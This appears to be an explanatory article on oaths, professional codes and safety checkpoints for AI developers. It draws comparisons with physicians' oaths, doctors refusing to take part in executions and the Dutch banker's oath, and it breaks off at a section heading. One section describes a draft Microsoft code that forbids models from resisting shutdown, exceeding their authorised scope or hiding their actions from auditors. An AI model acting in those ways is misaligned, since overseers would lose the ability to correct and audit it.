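# Oaths, professional codes and safety pauses in AI development, and what competition does to them

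## What oaths, codes and checkpoints are and how they could change conduct

People whose work can harm others can bind themselves in advance through oaths, codes of ethics and agreed pauses. Physicians have sworn oaths since antiquity, engineers in many countries need a licence for some kinds of work, and on a few occasions scientists have stopped their own experiments until they understood the dangers better. As AI systems have grown more capable, some researchers, companies and officials have proposed similar measures for the people who build them. Under any of these proposals, a developer who keeps a promise to go slowly may fall behind a competitor who made no such promise.

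An oath is a personal, usually public promise to follow stated duties that someone makes when entering a role. At the University of Toronto, for example, students who are starting out in biomedical research take a scientific oath (Woodley, 2012, *Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath*). A code of ethics is a written set of duties that a profession or employer issues, and it applies whether or not anyone swears to it. Microsoft's *Trust Code*, for example, sets standards of conduct for the company's staff.

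A profession is an occupation with required training, shared standards and a body that can discipline or exclude members. In medicine, the usual example, doctors need a licence, which is legal permission to practise. The authorities can withdraw it for misconduct, and a surgeon who loses it can no longer operate. Individual AI developers need no licence, so anyone a company hires may train a model, and no board can bar them from the work.

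A checkpoint is a point, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer must test a system and decide whether to continue. For example, a company might decide before training a model that it will test whether the finished model can help someone make a biological weapon, and delay the release if it can. A pause-and-evaluate norm is the expectation that work stops at a checkpoint until the system passes. Companies often write their checkpoints into a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A moratorium is a broader pause, in which everyone in a field agrees to temporarily stop a kind of research. In 1974, molecular biologists called for one on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms.

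### Codes for people and codes for models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a second sort of code, the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers how the company's own AI models behave. Under the draft, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It must stay within the scope people have authorised, and it may not gain extra access or hide traces of its actions from auditors, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains. The code outranks the policies of the organisation that deploys the model, and those policies outrank the user's wishes. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* notes that a model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking a rule.

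The staff code works differently. One of its pages, Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, commits employees to follow the company's Responsible AI Standard when they develop AI. An engineer reads it and decides how to act, with a salary and a career at stake. A developer trains a model towards its code rather than asking it to take an oath. Testers can then measure how well the training worked by putting the model through the same dilemma a thousand times, which nobody can do with an engineer. Microsoft plans tests of 15 behaviours, each broken down into features that graders can score, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In one scenario, the model must stop a file transfer without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. In another, a user seeks an emotional bond and the model must make clear that it is artificial.

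Microsoft has not trained its current models on the code, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The code also rests on a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law enforces. The company promises to build safe systems "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. The same unit of Microsoft wants to join the makers of state-of-the-art models by 2027, and its public consultation includes the question of how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary constraints, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Even if a model passed every test, that would not show whether the company will follow its code when doing so means losing customers.

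### Oaths proposed for scientists

Proposals to bind researchers by oath are much older than modern AI. The chemist Frederick Soddy, an early investigator of radioactivity, called for a scientists' oath before the philosopher Karl Popper took up the idea, as Smith (2007) recounts. In a 1968 talk in Vienna, Popper pointed out that the Hippocratic oath had been for apprentices, not graduates, and sketched a version for science students. They would have duties to the growth of knowledge, to their teachers and fellow researchers and, above all, to humanity. In the 1980s, a London campaign gathered 19 initial signatories for another oath, including three Nobel laureates, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) later counted sixteen oaths proposed for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century,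 most of them after 1970.

The best-known advocate was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, on moral grounds. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), he suggested guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath". He later endorsed the pledge of Student Pugwash, an American student group linked to the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which he had helped to found. Its signers promise to consider the ethics of their work before they act, and never to use their training for any purpose "intended to harm" people or the environment. The biologist John Sulston proposed an oath in 2001 because he feared that the pursuit of profit was creating conflicts of interest and eroding public trust in scientists. He wanted them to promise to do no harm and to be wholly truthful in public.

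The AAAS debated the idea in San Francisco in February 2001, and its committee on scientific freedom and responsibility then dropped it as neither practical nor useful. The committee's new chairman told the journalist Steve Farrar that there was "such tepid interest in it". Agreeing on a text was another obstacle, since one ethicist at the meeting had collected 101 existing or proposed codes for scientists and engineers. Rotblat replied that thousands of young scientists had signed the student pledge.

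Some critics thought an oath would have no effect, while others in the AAAS discussions feared that opponents of a line of research could use it to shut that research down. Stem-cell research was an obvious target. An oath against harm requires somebody to decide what harm is, and whoever decides gains power over what colleagues may study. Irving Lerch, who directed international affairs at the American Physical Society, recalled the loyalty oaths Americans had used in the 1950s to try to clear socialists out of the universities. He warned of handing control of science to "an authoritarian meritocracy" and added that what one culture considers socially constructive, another considers exploitation.

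The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected that researchers cannot foresee what others will make of their results. In the 1960s biologists moved the nuclei of adult frog cells into eggs without nuclei to find out whether genes switch off for good as an embryo develops. The resulting frogs were clones, but this was incidental to the experiment. An oath to avoid harmful research would have given the biologists no guidance about cloning.

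This is a good argument against a loose promise to do no harm. It is much weaker against the student pledge, which depends on what a person intends, because the frog biologists intended no harm to anyone. An even narrower promise, such as a refusal to work on nuclear weapons, leaves a would-be censor little to interpret. But a narrow promise covers only the dangers that people have already recognised.

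### Five routes from a promise to conduct

Advocates of oaths have seldom spelled out how the words would alter behaviour, but their arguments contain at least five routes.

The most modest way an oath could change conduct is by serving as a reminder. A person who knows the right thing to do may still not think of it when making a decision, and a recent promise can bring it to mind. Rotblat (1999), in *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium*, claimed little more than this when he wrote that an oath on graduation would have symbolic value and "might also generate awareness" among young scientists. If an oath is only a reminder, its effect should fade with time, and a notice on a screen might work as well.

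An oath could also shape how people see themselves. Someone who has publicly joined a body with duties to patients or citizens may come to see certain acts as unworthy of its members. Science has little ceremony of this kind. A research scientist writing for PBS had attended dozens of thesis defences without ever hearing the senior professors comment on scientists' role in society. The effect would be slow, and probably strongest on people at the start of their careers, which may be why Popper wrote for students.

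A shared promise can let colleagues refuse together. One physicist who declines to design a warhead changes little, because the laboratory finds another. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called on all scientists in all countries to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat, who quoted the appeal, concluded that the arms race would be over if everyone heeded it. But when a Japanese campaign asked individual scientists and engineers to renounce work on such weapons, fewer than 100 people in Japan signed, most of them not scientists, according to Journé and Reppy (2003) in *Paris workshop on Science, Ethics, and Society*. One reason was that individuals would sign only if their organisation did.

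Sulston particularly hoped that an oath would shield scientists from discrimination by employers "who might prefer them to be economical with the truth". An employee under oath can at least say that refusing is a duty rather than a whim. That may help with a reasonable manager, but the employee can still lose their job unless a law or contract backs the oath. Rotblat wanted whistle-blowing to become part of the scientist's ethos and admitted that reprisals might follow. He cited Mordechai Vanunu, the technician whom Israel imprisoned for revealing its nuclear weapons programme. Participants at the Paris workshop agreed that work on codes should include procedures for reporting illegal activity and protection for those who report it. They also heard that people can use a duty to report to pursue private grudges.

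The last route is punishment. If a body can investigate breaches of a written duty and expel or fine offenders, even people unmoved by the words have a reason to comply. Scientists' oaths have lacked such a body. When Smith welcomed a code of ethics that the British government's chief scientific adviser had launched in 2007, the first commenter on his blog asked what would happen to a scientist who broke it. The Paris workshop discussed licensing scientists as doctors are licensed, found arguments on both sides and left the matter to national academies.

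### What counts as evidence

A promise works only if people act differently than they would have without it. People's own reports are the weakest evidence of this. A physician who tells a survey that the oath influenced her may be right, but she has reasons to think well of herself and cannot observe the career she would have had without swearing it. A count of signatures is not evidence of influence, since it shows only that people were willing to sign.

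Experiments give better evidence of whether pledges change conduct. A researcher can randomly choose which participants sign a pledge, then give everyone the same chance to cheat for money. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in cheating larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the pledge. But the sums are usually small, the experiment may last only minutes, and participants may guess that someone is watching for dishonesty.

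The strongest evidence comes from choices at work, where keeping the promise costs money or puts a career at risk. Even there, the people who made the promise have to be comparable to those who didn't. Suppose that engineers who signed a pledge skip safety tests on 5% of projects and the others skip them on 15%. The pledge may have caused the gap, or careful engineers may have been more willing to sign. The evidence is best when something close to chance determined who made the promise and when, and when researchers can check what people did afterwards in records instead of relying on their memories.

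Checkpoints and moratoria rarely have a comparison group, so the useful evidence comes from cases where stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, such as when it fails a test while a rival is about to release. A company that has passed all its own checkpoints has not yet shown whether it would stop if it failed one.

### The social dilemma

Suppose two firms are each developing a powerful model, and each can either stop to test it or keep going. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to firm A, and the second is its value to firm B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic result.

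| | Firm B stops to test | Firm B keeps going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A stops to test** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A keeps going** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by going on. If B goes on, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by going on. Whatever B does, A does better by going on, and the same holds for B. So both go on and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off when everyone makes it.

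A promise changes the result only if it changes the firms' payoffs. Suppose both firms have promised to stop, and breaking the promise lowers a firm's payoff by 2, through fines, lost customers or staff who resign. If B stops, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by going on and 3 by stopping. If B goes on, A gets 1 − 2 = −1 by going on and 0 by stopping. Stopping is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because a firm otherwise gains 1 by breaking its promise. But under unilateral restraint, where only A faces the penalty, A stops, B goes on, and they get 0 and 4 respectively.

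The dilemma is milder if the firms fear their own product enough to consider winning with an untested system worse than a joint pause. Each 4 then becomes a 2, and each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. It goes on only for fear of being left behind. The firms need no fine, but they do need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the promise. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn took roughly this position on weapons research. He saw no need for a general scientists' oath, but said that if everybody swore to refuse such work, "then that would be OK". Which version fits AI better depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and a formal model of the race treats both as variables.

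Employees, firms and states each face the same problem separately, because they have different rivals and different things to lose. An engineer who refuses a task risks losing their salary, and a colleague may do the work anyway. A firm that pauses risks losing customers and investors. A state fears a hostile state, and no higher authority can fine either of them. Wolpert raised this last case when he asked Rotblat's supporters whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for their lofty moral position if they had refused to build the atomic bomb and Germany had then built one and won the war.

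Success at one level does not ensure success at the next. Employees who refuse together can halt their own company without stopping its competitors, and a law that halts every company in one country does not bind companies abroad. Even a treaty between states may not be enough. Journé and Reppy point out that the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme into the 1990s, although the 1972 convention had outlawed it. In 2001 the United States blocked a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention.

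## Physicians and the Hippocratic oath

The Hippocratic oath dates from the fourth century BCE and was written by either Hippocrates or one of his followers. *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* (Green, 2024) reprints a full English version. A physician who took the oath swore by Apollo and other gods to support his teacher as he would his own parents. He would teach only his own sons, his teacher's sons and pupils bound by the oath. He promised patients the best diet he could devise and protection from harm. He would not give anyone poison or give a pregnant woman a drug to end her pregnancy, and he would leave operations for bladder stones to surgeons. He would not seduce anyone in the houses he visited, and he would keep what he learned there secret. The only sanction is in the last line, where he wishes to prosper if he keeps the oath and to suffer the reverse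 if he breaks it.

No American medical student today recites the original Hippocratic oath, according to *The solemn truth about medical oaths*, an article by the Association of American Medical Colleges. In 2015 more than half of American medical school graduation ceremonies used an oath unique to the school, up from 9% in 1982. Researchers who compared 105 of these oaths found no element common to all of them, although most included confidentiality, avoiding harm, respect for teachers and the integrity of the profession.

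The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (2017), first adopted in 1948 after the crimes of Nazi doctors, is the closest thing physicians have to a common text. Physicians pledge to make their patient's health and well-being their first consideration, and not to use their medical knowledge to violate human rights, "even under threat". *The Revised Declaration of Geneva* (Parsa-Parsi, 2017) explains that the 2017 revision added promises to respect patients' autonomy and to look after one's own health.

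In many places, doctors can practise without swearing an oath. Green (2017), *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, found that 19 of the 27 British medical schools that answered its survey required an oath at graduation, and three others invited students to take one. But the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, does not require the oath for a licence and holds no data on who has taken it. It judges doctors by its own code, *Good Medical Practice*. Patients seem not to know this, since 88% of the 106 British adults in Green's later survey believed that their regular doctor had taken the oath. German doctors need not swear it either. According to HCPLive's *Revised Declaration of Geneva Could Replace Hippocratic Oath*, some countries have written the Declaration of Geneva into legally binding codes for physicians.

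### What American doctors say about their oath

*The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics* (Antiel, Curlin and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of 1,032 practising American physicians about the promises they had made as students. Nearly 80% had taken part in an oath ceremony, but only 26% said the oath had significantly influenced their practice or given them moral guidance, according to American Medical News' *Medical oaths less of a moral compass for physicians* (2011).

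The survey also asked where the doctors found ethical guidance. More than 90% named their personal sense of right and wrong, over a third named great moral teachers and 28% named their religious faith. Only 16% named the code of ethics of the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation. Farr Curlin, one of the researchers, concluded that taking the oath is "just something that happens" for most physicians.

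Self-reports like these can overstate or understate the oath's influence. They can understate it because medical school also shapes a doctor's sense of right and wrong, and someone who absorbed the duty of confidentiality at 23 may no longer remember where it came from. Religious doctors were more likely to call their oath influential, which suggests that its effect depends partly on the beliefs people already hold when they take it.

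### An experiment with medical students

Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, avoided self-reports by having 132 medical students in Munich make decisions online about real money. The students first answered questions about their background and choice of career. A random 37 then saw one more question that the other 95 did not. It contained the Declaration of Geneva and asked how important the Hippocratic oath should be for physicians today.

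Each student then played twelve short games in the role of "decider". The decider chose how many units of a good to provide, from 0 to 10. Each unit changed the payoffs of a recipient, who stood in for the patient, and three payers, who stood in for taxpayers or insurance customers. The decider and the payers started with 15 tokens each and the recipient with 5. A token was worth half a euro. Depending on the group, the recipient was another student, Amnesty International or a children's hospice in Munich. The instructions did not mention doctors or treatment. Afterwards the experimenters drew one game and one decider at random in each group and paid everyone accordingly.

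The games differed in who gained and who lost from each unit. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

| Game | Decider, per unit | Recipient, per unit | Each payer, per unit | Average units, oath not shown | Average units, oath shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | 4.07 | 5.08 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | 2.47 | 4.49 |
| 9 | +1 | +0.3 | −1 | 4.14 | 6.08 |
| 11 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 4.20 | 4.89 |

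In games 1 to 4, the deciders gave away their own money. Those who had not seen the oath provided 33% of the maximum on average, and those who had seen it provided 48%. The gap was widest in game 4, where giving was most wasteful because the recipient got only half a token for each token the decider gave up. The oath group gave 81% more than the others in that game, so each decider gave up about two extra tokens and the recipient got about one more.

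In the other eight games, the payers bore the cost of each unit, which was greater than the unit's total benefit. Deciders who had seen the oath provided about 25% more units. In game 9 they provided roughly 1.9 extra units, which gained the recipient 0.6 tokens and cost the three payers 5.8 tokens between them. Kesternich and colleagues point out that the oath contains nothing about the cost of treatment or choosing between patients. They conclude that such a norm protects patients from a doctor's self-interest but can leave society worse off by encouraging expensive treatment of little benefit.

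The evidence for reduced self-interest comes entirely from games 1 to 4. In game 9 the decider also earned a token for each unit provided, so the students who had just read a promise to put the patient first earned about 1.9 tokens more. A doctor paid for each procedure is in a similar position, and the oath gives no reason to perform fewer. In games 11 and 12, where the decider neither gained nor lost, the oath group provided somewhat more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

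The researchers suspect that the reminder was wearing off by those last games. If so, it faded within an experiment that took 15 minutes on average. The students also didn't swear an oath. They only read a text and gave an opinion on it, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an oath can work as a reminder when a few euros are at stake, but it doesn't show how a public ceremony affects a doctor ten years later.

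### German doctors under Nazism

A government can put far more pressure on doctors than a few euros can. AFP's *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023) summarises the report of a commission of 20 scholars convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to the commission, between 50% and 65% of non-Jewish German doctors had joined the Nazi party by 1945, a much higher share than in any other academic profession. The regime's eugenics and "euthanasia" programmes killed at least 230,000 people, including 7,000 to 10,000 children, and more than 300,000 people were forcibly sterilised. The commission rejected claims that only a few extremists took part and that the perpetrators were coerced.

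These figures show that a long tradition of medical ethics did not keep the profession as a whole out of these crimes. They do not separate doctors who had sworn an oath from those who had not, so they cannot show whether swearing one made anyone less likely to join the party or to kill.

Many of the doctors did not think they were abandoning medical ethics. During the Nazi era the medical community changed its understanding of ethics to fit the regime's doctrine, according to the Scimex press release *Reflecting on medicine's role in the Holocaust*. *Physicians and torture* (Grodin and Annas, 2007) describes how doctors came to see the nation as the body they were healing and its supposed enemies as the disease, and how Nazi propaganda presented the destruction of the "unworthy" as a treatment. Critics of scientists' oaths have objected that somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Here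 doctors and the state decided together, and a promise to do no harm could keep its wording while its meaning was reversed.

A reluctant doctor could not count on colleagues either. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) reports that the German Medical Society played the leading part in the regime's medical programme, beginning with the exclusion of Jewish physicians. Some of its members justified that persecution in the name of medical ethics. The article also lists money among the motives for joining the party, since many doctors were economically insecure and membership offered a way to advance.

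The medical profession responded with the Declaration of Geneva, and intended its wording about threats for the next such regime. The declaration left a gap that became visible after 2001. Grodin and Annas cite interviews with American physicians involved in interrogations in Iraq and at Guantánamo Bay. Some of them believed that they were not acting as physicians in this role, so duties to patients did not bind them.

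### Doctors and executions

American doctors have resisted the state more successfully over the death penalty. Since 1980 the AMA has held that a physician may not take part in an execution. Under its opinion a doctor may not prescribe the drugs, choose injection sites, monitor vital signs, give technical advice or attend in a professional role. A doctor may certify the death once someone else has determined it. But O'Reilly (2006), in *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution*, found that only Illinois and Kentucky barred physicians from taking part, and that several states required them to be present or to do more.

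In February 2006 California was preparing to execute Michael Morales, who had been convicted of rape and murder. The state executed prisoners with a sedative, then a drug that paralyses the muscles, then one that stops the heart. Morales's lawyers argued that earlier prisoners might have been conscious when the second and third drugs reached them. Judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that California could either use a sedative alone or have someone trained in anaesthesia confirm that Morales was unconscious. According to Human Rights Watch, the state had first proposed that the prison warden check this, and the judge had rejected the proposal.

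Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend but withdrew hours before the execution, after learning how directly they would have to take part. They wrote that "what is being asked of us now is ethically unacceptable". Fogel then allowed an overdose of the sedative if a licensed medical professional injected it. The prison could not find one who was willing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Halts Execution to Review Procedure*, and called the execution off. That December Fogel found that the state's use of lethal injection was "broken, but it can be fixed". California has not scheduled an execution since, and its governor declared a moratorium in 2019, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*.

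The refusal had this effect because the court had made medical skill a condition of the execution. Without the judge's order, the execution could have proceeded with no anaesthesiologist present. The two doctors cited medical ethics, and national and state medical societies had condemned the order, so the case is evidence that a shared professional rule can influence what doctors do. It provides little evidence about the oath, which the two doctors may or may not have had in mind.

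North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the same rule through its power over medical licences. In January 2007 it announced that doctors could be present at executions, as state law required, but that it might discipline any who did more to help. In February the state approved a new protocol that required a physician to monitor the prisoner for signs of undue pain. On 6 March the corrections department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no physician would risk discipline. The court cancelled the execution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases.

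The North Carolina case comes close to isolating the effect of threatening doctors' licences. The state had carried out an execution in August 2006, when the AMA's opinion was already 26 years old. Neither that opinion nor the doctors' oaths changed over the following months, but the threat of discipline was new. The test is imperfect because the revised protocol gave the physician an active task that some might have refused anyway, and because the department that blamed the board was suing it that same day.

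The department won in May 2009, when the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that the board had exceeded its authority, because a 1909 law envisaged a physician taking part in a professional role. The AMA's precepts still stood, but the board could no longer punish doctors for ignoring them. American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) described the board's policy as the only one of its kind in the country. The AMA's president protested that the profession, not a court, should set ethical precepts for doctors.

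Both states then changed their laws so that medical boards and doctors would be less of an obstacle:

- In California, voters passed Proposition 66 in November 2016. Under the section it added to the FindLaw edition of the *California Code, Penal Code*, no licensing board may discipline a health professional for work on an execution that the section authorises. Doctors kept their own right to refuse, since another section of the code makes their attendance voluntary and protects those who stay away from disciplinary action.
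- In North Carolina, an act of August 2015 removed the requirement that a physician be present. A "medical professional other than a physician" can now serve instead, under the text from the North Carolina General Assembly, and the names of those who carry out an execution are confidential.

North Carolina's change shows how a state can get around one profession's refusal by turning to another. Executions there have not resumed, although the Clearinghouse attributes the continuing halt to unrelated reasons.

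### Oath, licence, lawsuits and training

Doctors who treat patients well may be keeping an oath, protecting a licence, avoiding a lawsuit or acting from habits formed over years of training. Most evidence about medicine does not separate these reasons. Kesternich and colleagues ran an experiment because they could not see how to vary professional norms in real practice while holding money, peer pressure and the fear of lawsuits constant.

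The effect of malpractice law is easier to isolate, because legislatures change it while oaths stay the same. The Munich researchers describe a study by the economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod of reforms to American liability law. After a reform tied doctors' legal risk more closely to their own actions, they performed fewer unnecessary and harmful procedures at births. Any oath they had sworn had presumably not prevented those procedures before the reform. Measures of infant health changed little, which suggests that doctors did not alter their treatment of the most serious cases.

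Licensing is probably the biggest difference between medicine and unlicensed fields such as AI development, and critics of an oath for AI developers emphasise it. In the United States only state medical boards can discipline doctors for ethical violations, but they do not always use the power. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, found that few boards, if any, had seriously investigated complaints about doctors who took part in executions. When physicians in Georgia asked their board to punish such colleagues, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the physicians had no standing to complain. Boards also depend on doctors to report each other. In a national survey that the Commonwealth Fund summarises, 45% of physicians who personally knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague had failed at least once in the previous three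 years to report one.

Training is the hardest of the four to separate out. The American survey covered only medical school graduates and the Munich experiment only medical students, so neither study can show whether the oath would have the same effect on people outside medicine. In the Munich experiment, when the recipient was another student and the oath did not appear, the medical students gave away 27% of the maximum, about what other people give in such games. This suggests that choosing and studying medicine had not made them unusually generous with strangers, at least before they had patients of their own.

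Some British medical schools require an oath and a few do not, but all their graduates answer to the same regulator. A researcher could therefore study the oath's effect on doctors' conduct by comparing the disciplinary records of the two groups, although the schools may also differ in whom they admit and how they teach. This comparison would be harder in the United States, where nearly all medical schools hold an oath ceremony.

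## Oaths and codes tested by experiment: Dutch bankers, online honesty pledges and a software code

Dutch law requires an oath from everyone who works for a bank, including receptionists and marketing staff. The rule grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when the state had to rescue banks and the public lost trust in bankers. In 2009 a committee set up by the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) recommended a moral declaration for bank directors. An oath became compulsory for directors and supervisory board members in January 2013, and for all bank staff in January 2015. Loonen and Rutgers (2016), in *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, report that the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, opposed the extension and that the finance minister went ahead anyway.

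Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) include an English version of the Dutch banker's oath in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*. Bank staff swear or promise to work ethically and with care, to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to put the customer's interests at the centre. They also promise to obey the law, keep confidences, not abuse their knowledge, answer openly for their conduct and try to maintain trust in the financial sector.

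Loonen and Rutgers surveyed expectations of the oath in March 2014, when the law required only those at the top to swear it. They recruited 329 bank employees who dealt with customers and 477 consumers through a financial newspaper, a news site and two professional bodies. Among the employees, 61% disagreed that the oath would improve bankers' behaviour and 19% agreed. Among consumers, 36% disagreed and 35% agreed. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* later described the study as interviews with 800 bankers and reported that two thirds of staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it. But more than half of the respondents were consumers, and ordinary advisers did not yet have to swear the oath. Because the survey measured expectations, it cannot show how people behaved once they were under oath.

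The survey also found little agreement on what the central promise meant. When asked how to judge whether a bank had put the customer's interests first, 75% of the employees chose the transparency of the advice and only 1% chose the lowest cost to the customer, compared with 12% of consumers. An adviser could sell a customer an expensive product, explain it fully and sincerely believe he had kept his oath.

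### Discipline for breaking the banker's oath

Unlike the oaths scientists have proposed, the banker's oath came with a disciplinary body. Since April 2015, a foundation called Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken (STB) has handled complaints that bank staff have broken the code of conduct attached to the oath. Its disciplinary committee can issue a reprimand, order training at the offender's expense, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban someone from the industry for up to three years, according to NVB's *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021).

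*Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee had issued 214 rulings by the end of 2023. In 76 linked cases, it banned employees who had copied customers' signatures. The researchers excluded these and examined 141 other published rulings, slightly more than the annual totals imply. The committee upheld the complaint in 131 of them and imposed 101 bans, lasting from two weeks to three years. The largest group, 42 rulings, concerned employees who had looked up customers' data without a business reason.

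The system depended on the banks to report their own staff. Banks made 95% of the reports that led to a complaint before the committee. One large bank reported 215 cases, while another reported only 5. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the accused no longer worked for the bank where the conduct took place. Reporting someone who has already left does a bank little harm, whereas reporting a current manager could embarrass the people who have to make the report.

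By 2026 the arrangement was breaking down. In April some of the disciplinary judges stopped part of their work because the NVB wanted to change the rules in a way they believed would prevent them from doing the job with integrity, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Rechters bankentuchtrecht gaan in staking*. In September the foundation announced that it would end its agreement with the NVB from 1 October 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt* reports its complaint that banks referred almost only simple cases that had already led to dismissal or prosecution, and hardly ever reported managers. A large share of the earlier rulings involved staff who had left, which fits this complaint.

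The foundation wants a disciplinary system independent of the banks. An NVB spokesman replied that banks could perfectly well write the rules themselves, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB* reports. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, said he would first give the industry's own plan a chance, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken*.

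The campaign group HRIF.EU draws the opposite lesson in *Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven* (2026), which calls for an end to both the disciplinary system and the oath for ordinary staff. The group argues that the original aim of judging top bankers' moral decisions got lost when the oath spread to everyone. The published rulings give this argument some support, since an employer could punish many of the offences under an ordinary staff rule.

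### Disguised customers in 201 bank branches

Rulings show only whom the committee caught and punished. To learn how other employees behaved, Weitzel and Kirchler hired 51 professional auditors to pose as customers. Between August 2019 and March 2020, the auditors visited 201 branches of two large Dutch banks once each. The auditors did not know the study's purpose, and the bank advisers did not know they were being studied.

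Each auditor claimed to want a car that cost €8,000, to be considering a loan for the full price, and to have €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for the money. An independent Dutch institute for household finance advised someone in this position to keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car outright. A loan would benefit the bank but hurt the customer, who would pay fees and a much higher interest rate than the savings earned.

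The researchers randomly assigned the visits to three conditions:

- In the control condition, the auditor simply told this story.
- In the direct condition, the auditor first mentioned having heard that every bank employee takes the banker's oath, and asked what its purpose was.
- In the indirect condition, the auditor complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients. They then asked how this bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath.

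After leaving the branch, the auditor scored how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and how strongly the adviser had recommended using the savings, each from 0 to 6. If the loan scored higher, the researchers counted the adviser as putting the loan first.

Each condition had 67 visits. Advisers put the loan first in 31 of the control visits (46.3%), 24 of the indirect ones (35.8%) and 20 of the direct ones (29.9%). The drop of 16.4 percentage points after a direct mention of the oath was statistically significant, but the smaller drop after the indirect reminder was not. Part of the improvement was a shift to neutral advice, which favoured neither the loan nor the savings.

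Every adviser had already sworn the oath, including those in the control group. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reminding them of it. Nearly half of the control group still favoured the loan, so the oath had not ended the practice. The study cannot show whether the oath had made the practice less common, because it has no group of advisers who never swore.

The reminder may also have worked through fear rather than conscience. A customer who mentions the oath looks like someone who might file a complaint, and advisers know that a disciplinary committee exists. Weitzel and Kirchler suggest that naming the oath does more than draw attention to the customer's interests, because only the direct question had a clear effect. But the results for the two reminders differed by just four advisers, which could easily be chance. The direct question was also more striking, with auditors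 rating advisers' reaction to it at 4.0 out of 6 on average, against 2.9 for the indirect one.

Even so, this is better evidence than a survey or a laboratory game, because the advisers were doing their ordinary jobs and believed the customer was real. A ten-second question changed the advice of perhaps one adviser in six. But it is hard to get customers to ask it, and those who know about the banker's oath are probably also the most able to work out for themselves that they don't need the loan.

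Other attempts to improve the advice had less success. Weitzel and Kirchler describe a 2018 study in which Harms gave advisers at a Dutch bank ethics training, then sent in people posing as customers with a similar story. The training had no detectable effect. Officials may also be too hopeful about such measures. Before the oath study's results were known, 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy predicted them for a chance to win €25. They expected the direct reminder to help more than it did and wrongly expected the indirect one to work as well.

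Reminding bankers of their work can make them less honest, according to an earlier experiment. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Employees who had first answered questions about their leisure time reported winning 52% of the tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58%. The researchers blamed the industry's culture and mentioned an oath as a possible remedy.

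Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the test with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in cheating. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to take part in such a study may be unusually honest. If both sets of results are right, the effect of thinking about one's job depends on the workplace. Other things the job brings to mind, such as sales targets, could then weaken the effect of an oath.

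### Twenty-one honesty oaths compared

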